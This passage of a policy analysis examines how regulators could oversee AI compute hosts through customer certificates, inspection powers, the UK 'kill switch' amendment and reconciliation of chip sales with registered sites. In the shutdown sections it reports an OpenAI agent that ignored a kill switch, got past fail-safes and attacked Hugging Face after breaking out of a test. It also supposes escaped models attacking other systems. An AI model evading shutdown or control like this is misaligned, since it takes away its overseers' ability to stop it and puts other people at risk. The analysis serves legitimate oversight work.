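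A compute host should have to obtain a complete certificate before giving access, compare it once a month with the records it already keeps, and write down how it resolved any contradiction. The guidance for banks similarly recommends looking for red flags after transactions as well as before. The host should lose its protection if it relies on a certificate it has reason to know is false. Banks generally know less than exporters about the goods in a sale, but the law firm MassPoint PLLC notes that they may not rely on such statements from their customers either.

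The timetable in the 2004 proposal would be much too slow. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days, and 50,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. A compute regulator should answer within about a week. The host could keep serving the customer in the meantime, unless the regulator tells it to stop, because it can cut the customer off at any time during the contract. Exporters have to wait for an answer because they can't easily recover a chip once it has gone abroad. The customer might copy a half-trained model elsewhere during that week, but this risk seems reasonable to avoid suspending honest customers over a misunderstanding.

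The host should be protected from legal claims by the customer as well as from action by the regulator. If the host suspends an account because of a contradiction that the customer can't explain, the customer should not be able to sue for breach of contract. Otherwise a host with a $175 million contract would have a strong reason to accept a poor explanation.

Penalties for a false certificate should fall on the customer. US export law already has a suitable rule. Chan Robles' *Title 15*, an online copy of the regulations, includes a ban on false statements made to the government directly or "indirectly through any other person". Most certificates would stay in the host's files and never reach an official, so a compute law would have to go a little further and treat a certificate as a statement to the regulator from the moment the customer signs it.

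Suppose Tamarin rents the bare-metal provider's 20,000 accelerators and certifies that it will use them only to answer users' requests. Five weeks later, it asks the provider's support team to help restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of a half-trained model, across all 20,000. The provider has to ask why. If Tamarin explains that this was a two-day test and the power readings are consistent with that, the provider can record the answer and continue hosting Tamarin. If Tamarin lied and falsified other evidence to support the lie, Tamarin, not the provider, is liable.

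If the support manager instead told staff to close the request and stop asking about checkpoints, the provider would lose its protection, because it would have chosen not to look into a fact that contradicted the certificate it held.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is that the certificate will become a formality. People sign forms without reading them, and a developer willing to hide a training run would also sign a false statement. Allison and Triolo expected cloud companies to depend on their customers for much of the information required by the US government's January 2024 proposal, and doubted that this information would be enough for officials to judge the risks.

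The certificate would be a formality for honest customers, which is fine. It would be useful against dishonest ones mostly afterwards, because a developer that signed a statement giving the wrong number of accelerators would find it much harder to claim that it misunderstood the law than one that never answered a question. The employee who signed would have the same difficulty. Specific questions are more useful than a general promise to obey all applicable laws, because an investigator can compare the answers with the bills.

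The objection is stronger when the customer is a foreign shell company with no assets, which may not care about penalties. The certificate does little to deter such a customer, although an empty company renting thousands of accelerators is itself a warning sign. Hosts may also stop paying attention to how their capacity is used once they have a certificate, so good-faith protection has to depend on the monthly comparison as well as the certificate.

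Another objection is that small hosts would bear costs they can't recover. A size threshold would remove most of this problem, because a host with fewer than 6,300 H100s can never have a customer that needs a certificate. At the assumed price of $2 per H100 per hour, a customer at the threshold pays about $110 million a year. Even if a serious inquiry cost the host $50,000 in legal fees, that would be less than 0.05 per cent of that amount.

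An open-ended reason-to-know standard would be harder on small hosts, because it would apply to hosts of any size and small ones would need a lawyer to interpret it. When BIS examined this problem in 2004, it counted 149 companies that had applied for the relevant kind of licence the year before, and thought that up to 106 of them might be small. It concluded that the cost of its proposal would be minimal, partly because its training seminars cost between $75 and $350. This reasoning is not very convincing, since the time spent on inquiries could easily cost more than the seminar. But BIS also said that an inquiry should be reasonable for the company's circumstances, and it expected more of a manufacturer selling custom equipment than of a distributor selling standard goods. Similarly, a small reseller could rely on its orders and payments without buying software to monitor its customers'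 work.

Some hosts, even large ones, can't raise their prices. A landlord with a twenty-year lease may have no right to charge the tenant for new paperwork, or even to demand a certificate. The statute should therefore require the customer to provide the certificate, whatever the contract says, and to pay the reasonable cost of any inquiry caused by its incomplete answers. It should also give existing customers a few months to comply, so that a landlord doesn't have to choose between breaking the law and evicting its only tenant.

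The objection that hosts would become informers on their customers is harder to dismiss, because a host that has to report unresolved suspicions is an informer to some extent. Heim and colleagues point out that compute providers already have to report child sexual abuse material, and that some countries make telecommunications companies retain data about their customers' activities. These examples are not entirely reassuring, because abuse material is illegal in itself, whereas a large training run is usually a legitimate trade secret.

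The combined rule limits how much hosts inform on their customers in two ways. The developer reports its own run, and the host keeps the certificate unless the regulator demands it or the host finds a contradiction that the customer can't explain. The customer normally hears about a problem before the regulator does, because the host has to ask it for an explanation. This gives a dishonest customer some warning, so a regulator might want hosts to skip this step where there is strong evidence of fraud. But if hosts routinely reported customers in secret, honest developers would distrust them and have a reason to move to their own machines.

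Foreign customers have more reason to worry. Allison and Triolo reported that a group of French experts had warned their president about the privacy and trade-secret risks of American reporting rules for advanced models. A French developer that rents capacity in Virginia might agree to state on a form only that it has notified the French regulator, but it would be much less willing to let its host send training plans to Washington. Governments would first have to agree to recognise each other's notices, and a notice to a government outside such an agreement could not count.

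European legislators would also have to consider the Digital Services Act's ban on general monitoring duties. Requiring hosts to collect certificates from a few very large customers and check them against the hosts' existing billing records would probably not breach the ban. A duty to run classification software on every account would be much easier to challenge, particularly if the software had to examine what customers stored.

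## Information and inspection powers over hosts

If hosts keep certificates and billing records themselves, a regulator needs a legal way to obtain them. It may also need to question staff, walk through a building or measure what the chips are doing. Courts in the US and Europe expect stronger reasons for more intrusive steps. The table lists seven powers, from least to most intrusive, with conditions that a statute could attach to each.

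| Power | Trigger | Who authorises it | What the host can supply | How the host can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information notice | The regulator needs the answer to check compliance | A senior official | Customer record, certificate, bills, meter readings | Tribunal, before the deadline |
| Preservation order | Someone might delete relevant records | A senior official, for 90 days | Nothing leaves the host; it stops deleting | Tribunal, but the host complies meanwhile |
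| Interview | Documents leave a specific gap | A senior official | Staff who handled deliveries, sales or support | Tribunal; the employee may bring a lawyer |
| Outside audit | Records conflict or look unreliable | The head of the regulator | Contracts, invoices and inventories to compare | Tribunal, on the need, the cost or the auditor |
| Site entry | Reasonable suspicion of a breach that a visit could confirm | A judge, unless the occupier agrees | Access to halls, racks and labels | Court that issued the warrant |
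| Technical measurement | Records and a visit can't show what the chips are doing | A judge, who sets the method and duration | Power readings, chip counters | Same court, before recordings leave the site |
| Emergency suspension | Imminent serious harm that stopping the machines could prevent | A minister, then a judge within 48 hours | Cutting access or power | Urgent court hearing, with possible compensation |

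A regulator should normally move down the table only when answers are missing or contradictory. But the statute shouldn't require it to use every power in turn, because a slow inquiry could outlast an eight-week training run.

### Information notices

A good notice specifies the customer or site, the dates, the records required, the reason and the deadline. A demand for "all documents concerning AI" would occupy a cloud provider for months and produce mostly irrelevant material. The 30 days suggested earlier for producing a customer record are enough for routine checks. If the regulator suspects an unreported training run is under way, it needs a shorter deadline, perhaps five working days.

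The notice also has to be limited to information the host has. A cloud provider can supply a customer's chip-hours, but a colocation operator asked for its tenant's FLOP count would have to guess or leave the answer blank.

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, is the main limit on such demands in the US. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), banks argued that a law making them keep records of their customers' transactions breached the amendment. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the banks held the records themselves and the government still needed legal process, such as a subpoena, to see them. A law that makes hosts keep customer records until the regulator demands them follows the same pattern.

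A power to demand records is easier to get wrong than a duty to keep them. Los Angeles made hotels record their guests' details and show the register to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could be arrested on the spot. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the duty to show the register, but not the duty to keep it, which nobody had challenged. The five-to-four majority objected that hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral person review the demand before they were punished.

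A compute statute can easily meet this requirement by letting a host take the notice to a tribunal before the deadline and barring any penalty until the tribunal has ruled. Most hosts would never use this option. Records might disappear while the tribunal deliberates. The Court suggested that police could guard a hotel register until the hearing, and a preservation order does the same for digital records.

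A government could try to avoid this by arguing that data centres are "closely regulated", a category in which inspectors need less permission, but relying on that argument would be an unnecessary risk. In *Patel* the Court counted only four such industries in its history: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, although they need licences and follow many other rules.

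*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limits what the government can obtain from a third party without a warrant. The FBI had collected 127 days of location records for a suspect's phone from his phone company. The Court held that this was a search that required a warrant, because the records gave such a complete account of his movements. The number of chips a company rented in June reveals nothing so personal. Logs of when and from where each engineer signed in would be more like the phone records, so the government should not use an ordinary notice to obtain them.

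Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, applies this case law to hosts. Lu thinks the government can probably require objective figures, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long, but may violate the Fourth Amendment if it makes providers open customers' encrypted data. The First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. Lu thinks the government can still require routine usage figures under it, but not subjective judgements about a customer. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal came close to requiring such judgements, because providers would have had to report models that could assist cyberattacks without being told how to identify them. The government should therefore use notices to request facts such as the number of accelerators a customer used, and never to ask providers whether a customer's model seems dangerous.

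Data-protection law in the EU and the UK covers information about people, including directors' names, engineers' log-ins and interview notes, but not megawatts, chip counts or most company bills. A host may disclose personal data when a law requires it to, but the regulator must not ask for more than it needs.

Trade secrets give a host even less reason to refuse. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive does not let a company withhold information that the law requires it to give a public authority. The regulator's duty of secrecy protects the developer instead. Article 78 of the AI Act, for example, requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and source code that they obtain under the Act.

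Demands from foreign authorities are harder to enforce. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a non-EU authority's order to hand over personal data is not enforceable by itself and normally must be based on an international agreement. An American regulator that wanted the names of people who managed an account at a French host would do better to ask its French counterpart.

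### Preserving records and questioning staff

The Stored Communications Act offers a US model for preservation orders. A government agency can tell a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while it seeks a court order or other legal process. The request doesn't need a judge's approval, which seems reasonable because the provider doesn't disclose anything at this stage. The Act covers businesses that offer computer storage or processing to the public, so it should apply to a cloud provider but probably not to a data centre landlord. A compute statute would need to cover both cloud providers and landlords.

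An order to keep every reading could be very expensive. If a cloud provider took nine readings a second from each of 20,000 chips, as in the best recent classification study, it would collect more than 15 billion readings a day. Hourly averages would be enough to estimate a customer's total compute, so the order should require only those.

The host might also warn its customer about the inquiry. The statute could let the regulator forbid this for 14 days and require a judge's approval for a longer ban. A permanent ban would be unfair to the customer, who may have an innocent explanation but can't offer it without knowing about the inquiry.

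Interviews are useful because some facts are never written down. A technician may remember that a tenant replaced all its servers in April, and a support manager may admit telling staff to stop asking about checkpoints. The regulator should share the topics in advance, so that the employee can check dates and the host can object to questions about unrelated customers.

Someone who is required to answer an inspector's questions may have to admit to an offence. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found a trial unfair because prosecutors relied on answers that government inspectors had compelled the defendant to give. A European statute should therefore bar prosecutors from using compelled answers against the person who gave them, except in a prosecution for lying. In the US, an individual can refuse to give answers that might be incriminating, but a company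 can't refuse to produce its records on that ground.

### Audits and site entry

An audit suits disagreements about numbers. The auditor can compare contracts, invoices, chip inventories and meter readings for a whole year, then report only the totals. A developer will probably find this easier to accept than an official copying its files.

The host normally pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. Anthropic's draft US law on AI safety has a rule for a similar problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, an AI company may pay its evaluators only if the payment does not affect their independence. That is hard to verify, so it would be safer for the regulator to choose the auditor and set the fee, with the host still paying.

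American law generally requires a warrant if a business refuses to let an inspector in. *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) established this for workplace safety inspections. It also allowed judges to issue warrants without evidence of a particular breach if the agency had picked the business under a neutral plan. A compute regulator could therefore inspect a random sample of large sites each year as well as the ones it suspects. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002) that business premises have some protection too, and found a violation where inspectors had wide powers to search offices without a judge's prior approval.

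A colocation site has two occupiers, the operator and the tenant. The operator controls the building, but the tenant's racks may be in a locked cage that only the tenant can enter. A warrant that named only the operator could leave inspectors unable to reach the servers, so it should name both.

Inside a data centre, inspectors can count servers, read model and serial numbers, and follow cables to see which halls share a network. Checking model numbers would expose a tenant that had installed newer chips than it declared, which a power meter can't do. But a visit reveals very little about what the chips were calculating the month before. A judge should therefore ask whether seeing the hardware would settle a specific question, and whether a written request would do as well.

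### Measuring the work

A regulator that attaches its own meter or asks for readings from inside the chips starts to learn about the computing work being done. In the US, the constitutional limits on such measurements depend largely on who takes them and why. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a private company that conducts a search for its own purposes, but it does apply if the company is acting as the government's agent.

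Courts have considered when a company becomes a government agent mostly in cases about images of child abuse. US law requires online services to report the images they find, but not to look for them. Several federal appeals courts have held that a company such as Google or Facebook is not a government agent when it scans its own platform voluntarily. Lu infers that a cloud provider could pass on what it already knows, but that a law compelling it to look inside customers' training data might make it a government agent. The big providers monitor their machines for performance and security, but there is no public sign that they examine the models being trained. If a new law required them to, it would be hard to argue that they were doing it voluntarily.

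The same cases raise a problem for regulators who rely on classifiers. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have held that when software flags a file and no employee looks at it, an official who opens the file without a warrant goes beyond the company's own search. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed officials to open such files without a warrant. A regulator in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, might face this objection if it examined a customer's job that only a cloud provider's software had flagged.

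The cases concern emails and images, and may not apply to power readings, which reveal far less. Having an employee review each alert, as suggested earlier, would help, but an employee who does so only because the law requires it looks more like a government agent. The regulator can avoid the question by treating the provider's alert as a reason to write to the customer, and getting a warrant before examining the job.

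The dispute is sharper when the data is encrypted. Many commentators compare an encrypted file to a locked briefcase, which the police normally need a warrant to open. But the law professor Orin Kerr argues that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never stopped the government from translating what it lawfully holds. Lu reports both positions and notes that courts have not settled whether customers can reasonably expect privacy for data in the cloud.

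A provider may also be unable to obey an order to reveal a customer's data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell confidential computing, which keeps their own staff from seeing that data, so obeying could mean building a way in. Lu argues that making engineers write the code for this would be compelled speech. Apple made the same argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted its help unlocking an iPhone, but the government dropped the case before the court ruled. A judge might well reject the argument and treat the code as a tool rather than an expression of opinion.

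A compute regulator would gain little from fighting for access to encrypted data, because encryption doesn't hide the chip count or rental dates. The statute should rule out demands for decryption keys or new ways around encryption. To protect the customer's secrets, a warrant for measurement should also limit how often the instrument takes a reading and how long anyone keeps the recordings.

### What EU and UK law already allows

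Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act give the European Commission strong powers over the providers of general-purpose models, but not over the cloud companies that host them. A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and any further information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying with the Act. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong or misleading answers.

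Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or if the Office needs to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult the board of national representatives. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through the programming interface or other technical means. The Office does not need a judge's approval in advance, but the provider can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

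Neither article lets the Commission request information from a data centre or enter one. The Commission could ask the developer for its cloud invoices, and probably should if it is suspicious, but the developer would choose which invoices to send. The articles apply to Google and Microsoft only because those companies also develop models, and the Commission's questions would still have to concern the company's own model rather than a customer's.

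The UK comes closer to having inspection powers over hosts. Gowling WLG explains that under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Ofcom would monitor data centres through information requests and inspections, and could order them to fix problems. The bill amends 2018 regulations that already give inspectors of essential services most of the powers in the table. An inspector can enter business premises at any reasonable time without a warrant, require the operator to leave equipment and records undisturbed, take statements, and carry out tests. Operators can appeal to a tribunal against an enforcement notice or a penalty, but the regulations provide no separate appeal against the inspection.

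These powers let Ofcom gather information in many ways, but their purpose is limited to checking whether the service is secure and reliable. Gowling WLG notes that the requirements focus on the operator's own networks and systems. Ofcom could send an engineer to test a data centre's cooling controls, for example, but if it demanded a tenant's training schedule, the operator could reasonably reply that this had nothing to do with keeping the site running.

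A government amendment may widen the bill's reach. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers tabled it on 19 October 2026 to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen, and that secondary legislation and a consultation will follow. Commentators disagree about its scope. Smith (2026) warned in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Smith argued that a model's developer could count as a critical supplier to a data centre that used the model.

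In the opinion piece *Cyber security*, Miller, the technology chief of an AI security company, argues that the clause does too little. By Miller's account, the government could gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary and might not happen at all. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

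The two readings are compatible if the clause gives ministers wide powers once something has gone wrong. Much will depend on the secondary legislation. On either reading, the clause would do little to help find training runs, because a run that goes smoothly causes no incident. It would help more after an event like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

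Smith also objects that regulation delays access to the best models. He cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. This is a serious problem for a country that depends on foreign models, but it is a stronger argument against conditions on releasing a model than against a power to ask a British data centre for its delivery log.

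The bill had apparently not become law by the start of December. The House of Commons finished its first consideration of the bill on 16 June, the Lords debated amendments from the summer into October, and MPs debated it again, probably in late November. On 30 November the government still planned to pass it, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Even after the bill passed, the data-centre duties would need secondary legislation before they took effect.

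### The British dispute over emergency shutdown

Some MPs wanted the same bill to let ministers turn data centres off. In *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause allowing regulations to give the Secretary of State this power in an emergency. Eleven colleagues from several parties supported him, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

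To order a shutdown, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe large-scale harm to human life. Data centres used for AI would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister, and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. Breaching these duties would be a crime.

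The order would not need a judge's prior approval, but the minister would have to explain it to Parliament within seven days. The clause also allows an application to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements and order compensation, but this right is attached to a separate power to close premises when an operator has broken the preparation rules or seems about to. An operator that received an ordinary shutdown order would apparently have to rely on judicial review, the general procedure for challenging government decisions. This gap is odd, since the ordinary order could cost just as much.

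The definitions cause a bigger problem. The emergency must involve an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre, and the clause defines that phrase as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A model still in training is available to neither. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI and a backer of the amendment, said the amendment would also help if the government believed that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain, but the text doesn't obviously allow that. It might even exclude an unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory's tests and attacked a hospital.

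The government did not endorse the amendment. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones then proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net". In September, however, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. The bill also contains a power to give directions where national security is at risk, according to a minister's amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). A minister might try to use such a direction to close a data centre, but it would be better to settle before an emergency whether the power extends that far.

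Another UK proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, would have the government monitor "precursors" to superintelligence. Monitoring suits training better than Sobel's clause does, because it can start before anything has gone wrong. But a host can't recognise a precursor unless the law defines it by something the host can see, such as the number of chips running one job.

On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It lists ten gaps in British AI law, including no legal power to access models, weak controls on training and internal use, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is not a regulator and relies on companies' cooperation. The committee warns that cooperation does not guarantee access before release,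 or any action when the Institute and a company disagree about safety. Lord Tarassenko had already proposed amendments in the Lords to give the Institute statutory powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

The committee also points out that American and Chinese companies outside UK jurisdiction develop most of the advanced models. This strengthens the case for powers over hosts, since the UK can regulate a data centre in Wales even when its tenant has its headquarters in California. But such powers can do little alone, because a British minister cannot shut down a model that its developer trains in Texas and serves to British users from there.

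The best practical argument for a host-level power is that a developer's own controls may fail. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch", got past several fail-safes, and kept running until people intervened manually. A host can stop a system by cutting the electricity, whatever the software does, but only while the system remains on that host's machines. Anthropic has warned that a self-replicating AI worm could spread without data centres.

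A minister's order to shut a shared site could disable hospital systems, as the data-centre failures of July 2022 did. The order should therefore cover only the smallest part of the site that will stop the danger, such as one account at a cloud provider or one tenant's racks at a colocation site. It should also require the host to preserve the customer's disks. Developers save checkpoints regularly, so a pause would usually lose them hours of progress rather than the whole run. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, 20,000 idle accelerators would cost nearly $1 million a day, so compensation for a wrongful order would be affordable if courts heard the case quickly.

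Anthropic's draft US law gives companies the most protection against a mistaken order. The Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge, who could halt a model's release only for risks such as more than 50 people killed or injured or $1 billion in damage. That process may suit a release planned weeks ahead, but it could be too slow for an attack already in progress. A minister should be able to act alone for 48 hours and then have to persuade a judge. Sobel's exercises are worth adopting even without his shutdown power, because an operator that has never practised cutting off one tenant may cut off all of them.

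### An unreported run at a colocation site

This example returns to Fenwick Data Halls, the colocation operator from the earlier sample entry, whose only tenant is Larkspur AI. The law in this example requires notice of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. This time Larkspur has given no notice of a run. It has declared 40,000 H100s in its capacity return and certified that it uses them only to answer users' requests. On Thursday 24 June 2027, a former Larkspur engineer tells the regulator that the company has been training a very large model at Fenwick since 1 June.

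The regulator can start with its own files, which requires no legal power. At 40 per cent utilisation, 40,000 H100s would take 73 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the run would reach that total around 13 August. The engineer's claim is therefore plausible, and there seems to be time to check it.

The regulator should ask Fenwick first, even though Larkspur knows the answer. Larkspur can't alter Fenwick's meter readings or delivery log, but a letter to Larkspur would give it time to alter its own records. Fenwick has a reason to protect Larkspur, its only tenant, so the regulator forbids Fenwick to mention the inquiry for 14 days.

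It sends Fenwick a preservation order and an information notice the same day. Fenwick has five working days to provide half-hourly power readings since 1 May, the delivery log, a list of network links leaving the site, and Larkspur's certificate.

Fenwick replies on 1 July. The power has stayed close to 55 megawatts day and night since the start of June, which fits either training or a long batch of inference. Larkspur declared 40,000 H100s, which usually come eight to a server, so the delivery log should list about 5,000 servers. Instead, it shows that Fenwick's staff signed for 389 complete racks of a type that holds 72 Blackwell chips, or about 28,000 chips in total. These draw roughly as much power as the declared H100s.

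This discovery shortens the timetable, because 28,000 Blackwell chips can reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 41 days, by around 12 July. It also gives the regulator a breach that is much easier to prove than a secret training run. Larkspur declared a capacity of 632 million TPP, but its real capacity would be about 1.1 billion.

The regulator now sends Larkspur a preservation order and a notice with a reply due on Tuesday 6 July. The regulator asks to visit and requests an inventory of chips, the planned FLOP of any training run, and a summary of jobs since 1 June, with the number of chips and hours used for each. Three working days is a short deadline, but the software that assigns jobs to chips can produce the summary fairly easily, and Larkspur can ask the tribunal for more time.

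Larkspur may have an innocent explanation for some of this, such as having changed its order from H100s to Blackwell chips and forgotten to correct the return, while using the chips as it certified. If so, the job summary and a visit would support its account, and the regulator could close the inquiry into the training run. If Larkspur was training a model but planned to use only 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it didn't have to give notice of the run, but its certificate was still false.

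Suppose instead that Larkspur insists it has 40,000 H100s and refuses the visit. Entry is now justified because Fenwick's log conflicts with Larkspur's return on a physical fact, inspectors can settle it in an afternoon by reading labels, and Larkspur has had a chance to explain. A judge could issue a warrant on 7 July for both Fenwick's halls and Larkspur's racks. The warrant should allow inspectors to count the chips and copy the job logs, but not the model, its training data or users' messages.

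The engineer's claim alone would not have justified entry on 24 June, since a former employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge, and asking Fenwick took little effort. If Fenwick had reported that Larkspur was loading racks onto lorries, the regulator could have gone straight to a judge. Technical measurement would be worth requesting only if the job logs were missing or implausible.

If the regulator confirms the run from the logs, it can order Larkspur to file the notice it should have sent by 2 May. It still has no grounds for an emergency suspension, because failing to report a large model doesn't show that the model is endangering anyone. If the logs also showed that the model had broken out of its test environment and was attacking other companies' systems, the minister could order Fenwick to cut the power to Larkspur's racks that night, and would have two days to justify the order to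 a judge.

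## Finding unregistered hosts and enforcing the duty

The regulator could investigate Larkspur because its host, Fenwick, was registered and had a delivery log to hand over. When a host never registers, the regulator has no file to start from and has to look for the host in records that other people keep.

A regulator can miss a site that another agency already has on record. In April 2013, a fertiliser store in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The company had told a state agency that it held about 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. But it had never registered with the Department of Homeland Security, which required sites with far smaller amounts to do so. The department would have learned that the store existed if it had compared its own list with the state agency's.

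### Records to compare with the register

| Record | What it reveals | When | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection requests | Location, megawatts, applicant | Often years before the chips arrive | Sites with their own power; old sites that switch to AI |
| Planning and air-quality permits | Buildings, generators, owner | Usually before construction | Later changes; permits that nobody puts online |
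| Chip sales and customs data | Number of chips, sometimes model and buyer | Weeks or months after the sale | Smuggling, resale, the building |
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment | Weeks after a visible change | Chips, tenants, most small sites |
| Developers' notices and certificates | The hosts a developer uses | 30 days before a large run | Developers who don't report |

Developers' declarations are the easiest to check. The regulator already holds both the developers' notices and the register, so it can find unregistered hosts by looking for sites that appear only in the notices. This works only with honest developers, but they may well use hosts that don't know they have to register.

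Grid records give the earliest warning. The regulator can ask network companies for a list of every connection above 10 megawatts and rule out those serving other users, such as steelworks and hospitals. This would miss some sites that generate their own electricity, though permits may reveal those. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025.

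Satellite images are more useful for checking a known site than for finding a new one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, because their cooling equipment sets them apart from other buildings. In the Federation of American Scientists report, however, a trained imagery analyst considers images poorly suited to finding even very large data centres from scratch, since the buildings may look too generic.

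Epoch AI's experience supports the more cautious view. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news, company announcements or another database, and then looks at images. The regulator should likewise get addresses from grid and permit records and use images to check them.

Images can also test a host's claims about timing. The data-centre company Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. Epoch AI judged that one building at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia was operating, partly because an image showed its cooling fans moving.

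### What public tracking achieves

Epoch AI started its data-centre database with 13 American sites in November 2025 and now covers nearly 100 worldwide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that on 3 December 2026 the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. That coverage is impressive for an organisation with no legal powers, but the database probably leaves out more than half of the total. The interval is wide partly because the total is also an estimate, as chip companies mostly do not disclose exact sales. Coverage also varies by country, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

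Epoch AI estimates the power of the sites it covers from the number and type of their cooling units. Where it could compare its estimates with another figure, they were 77 to 118 per cent of that figure. The estimates are accurate enough to show that a 200-megawatt site should register. But with the 1.4-fold margin of error mentioned earlier, a site estimated at 12 megawatts could be anywhere from about 9 to 17, so the regulator would have to ask the operator whether it was above a 10-megawatt threshold.

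Mistakes about equipment can be much larger. Epoch AI's model once put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts because analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They caught the error because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 megawatts.

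A register with a 10-megawatt threshold would therefore include many sites that public tracking is likely to miss, and more sites will be missed as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, matching the performance of today's 10-megawatt cluster would take about 2.4 megawatts in three years. The paper recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, partly for this reason.

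### A worked reconciliation

A regulator can compare the chips sold into its country with the chips on its register. It can ask the chipmakers what they sold, or estimate sales from customs records, as Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes for a database of chip imports. The figures below are invented.

| Item | H100 equivalents | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Sold into the country | 600,000 | ± 30,000 |
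| On the register | − 470,000 | Assumed exact |
| In warehouses or awaiting installation | − 30,000 | ± 15,000 |
| Retired, broken or re-exported | − 25,000 | ± 10,000 |
| At sites too small to register | − 50,000 | ± 25,000 |
| **Left to investigate** | **25,000** | **± 43,000** |

A single site with 25,000 H100s would draw about 35 megawatts and could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 117 days. The regulator would want to know about such a site. But if the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is larger than the remainder. The true number could be anywhere from zero to nearly 70,000, or above 100,000 if all the errors went in the same direction. The 5 per cent error in the sales figure alone is enough to hide the site.

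Estimates of how many chips have actually gone missing are no more precise. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of the diversion has been discovered, which Epoch AI puts at 10 to 80 per cent.

The regulator can get a much clearer answer by matching buyers to registered sites one at a time. Suppose sales records show 14 buyers with more than 6,300 H100 equivalents each. The regulator matches 13 of them but finds no registered site for the fourteenth, which bought 24,000. It can write to that company even if it doesn't know how many chips the country's universities own.

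To do this, it needs records from server makers as well as chipmakers, because Nvidia may know only that it sold the chips to Dell. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers, server makers and distributors. A buyer could still split its orders among shell companies, so the ownership checks described earlier matter here too.

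According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, the Singapore company mentioned earlier, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

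### Learning from banks' suspicious-activity reports

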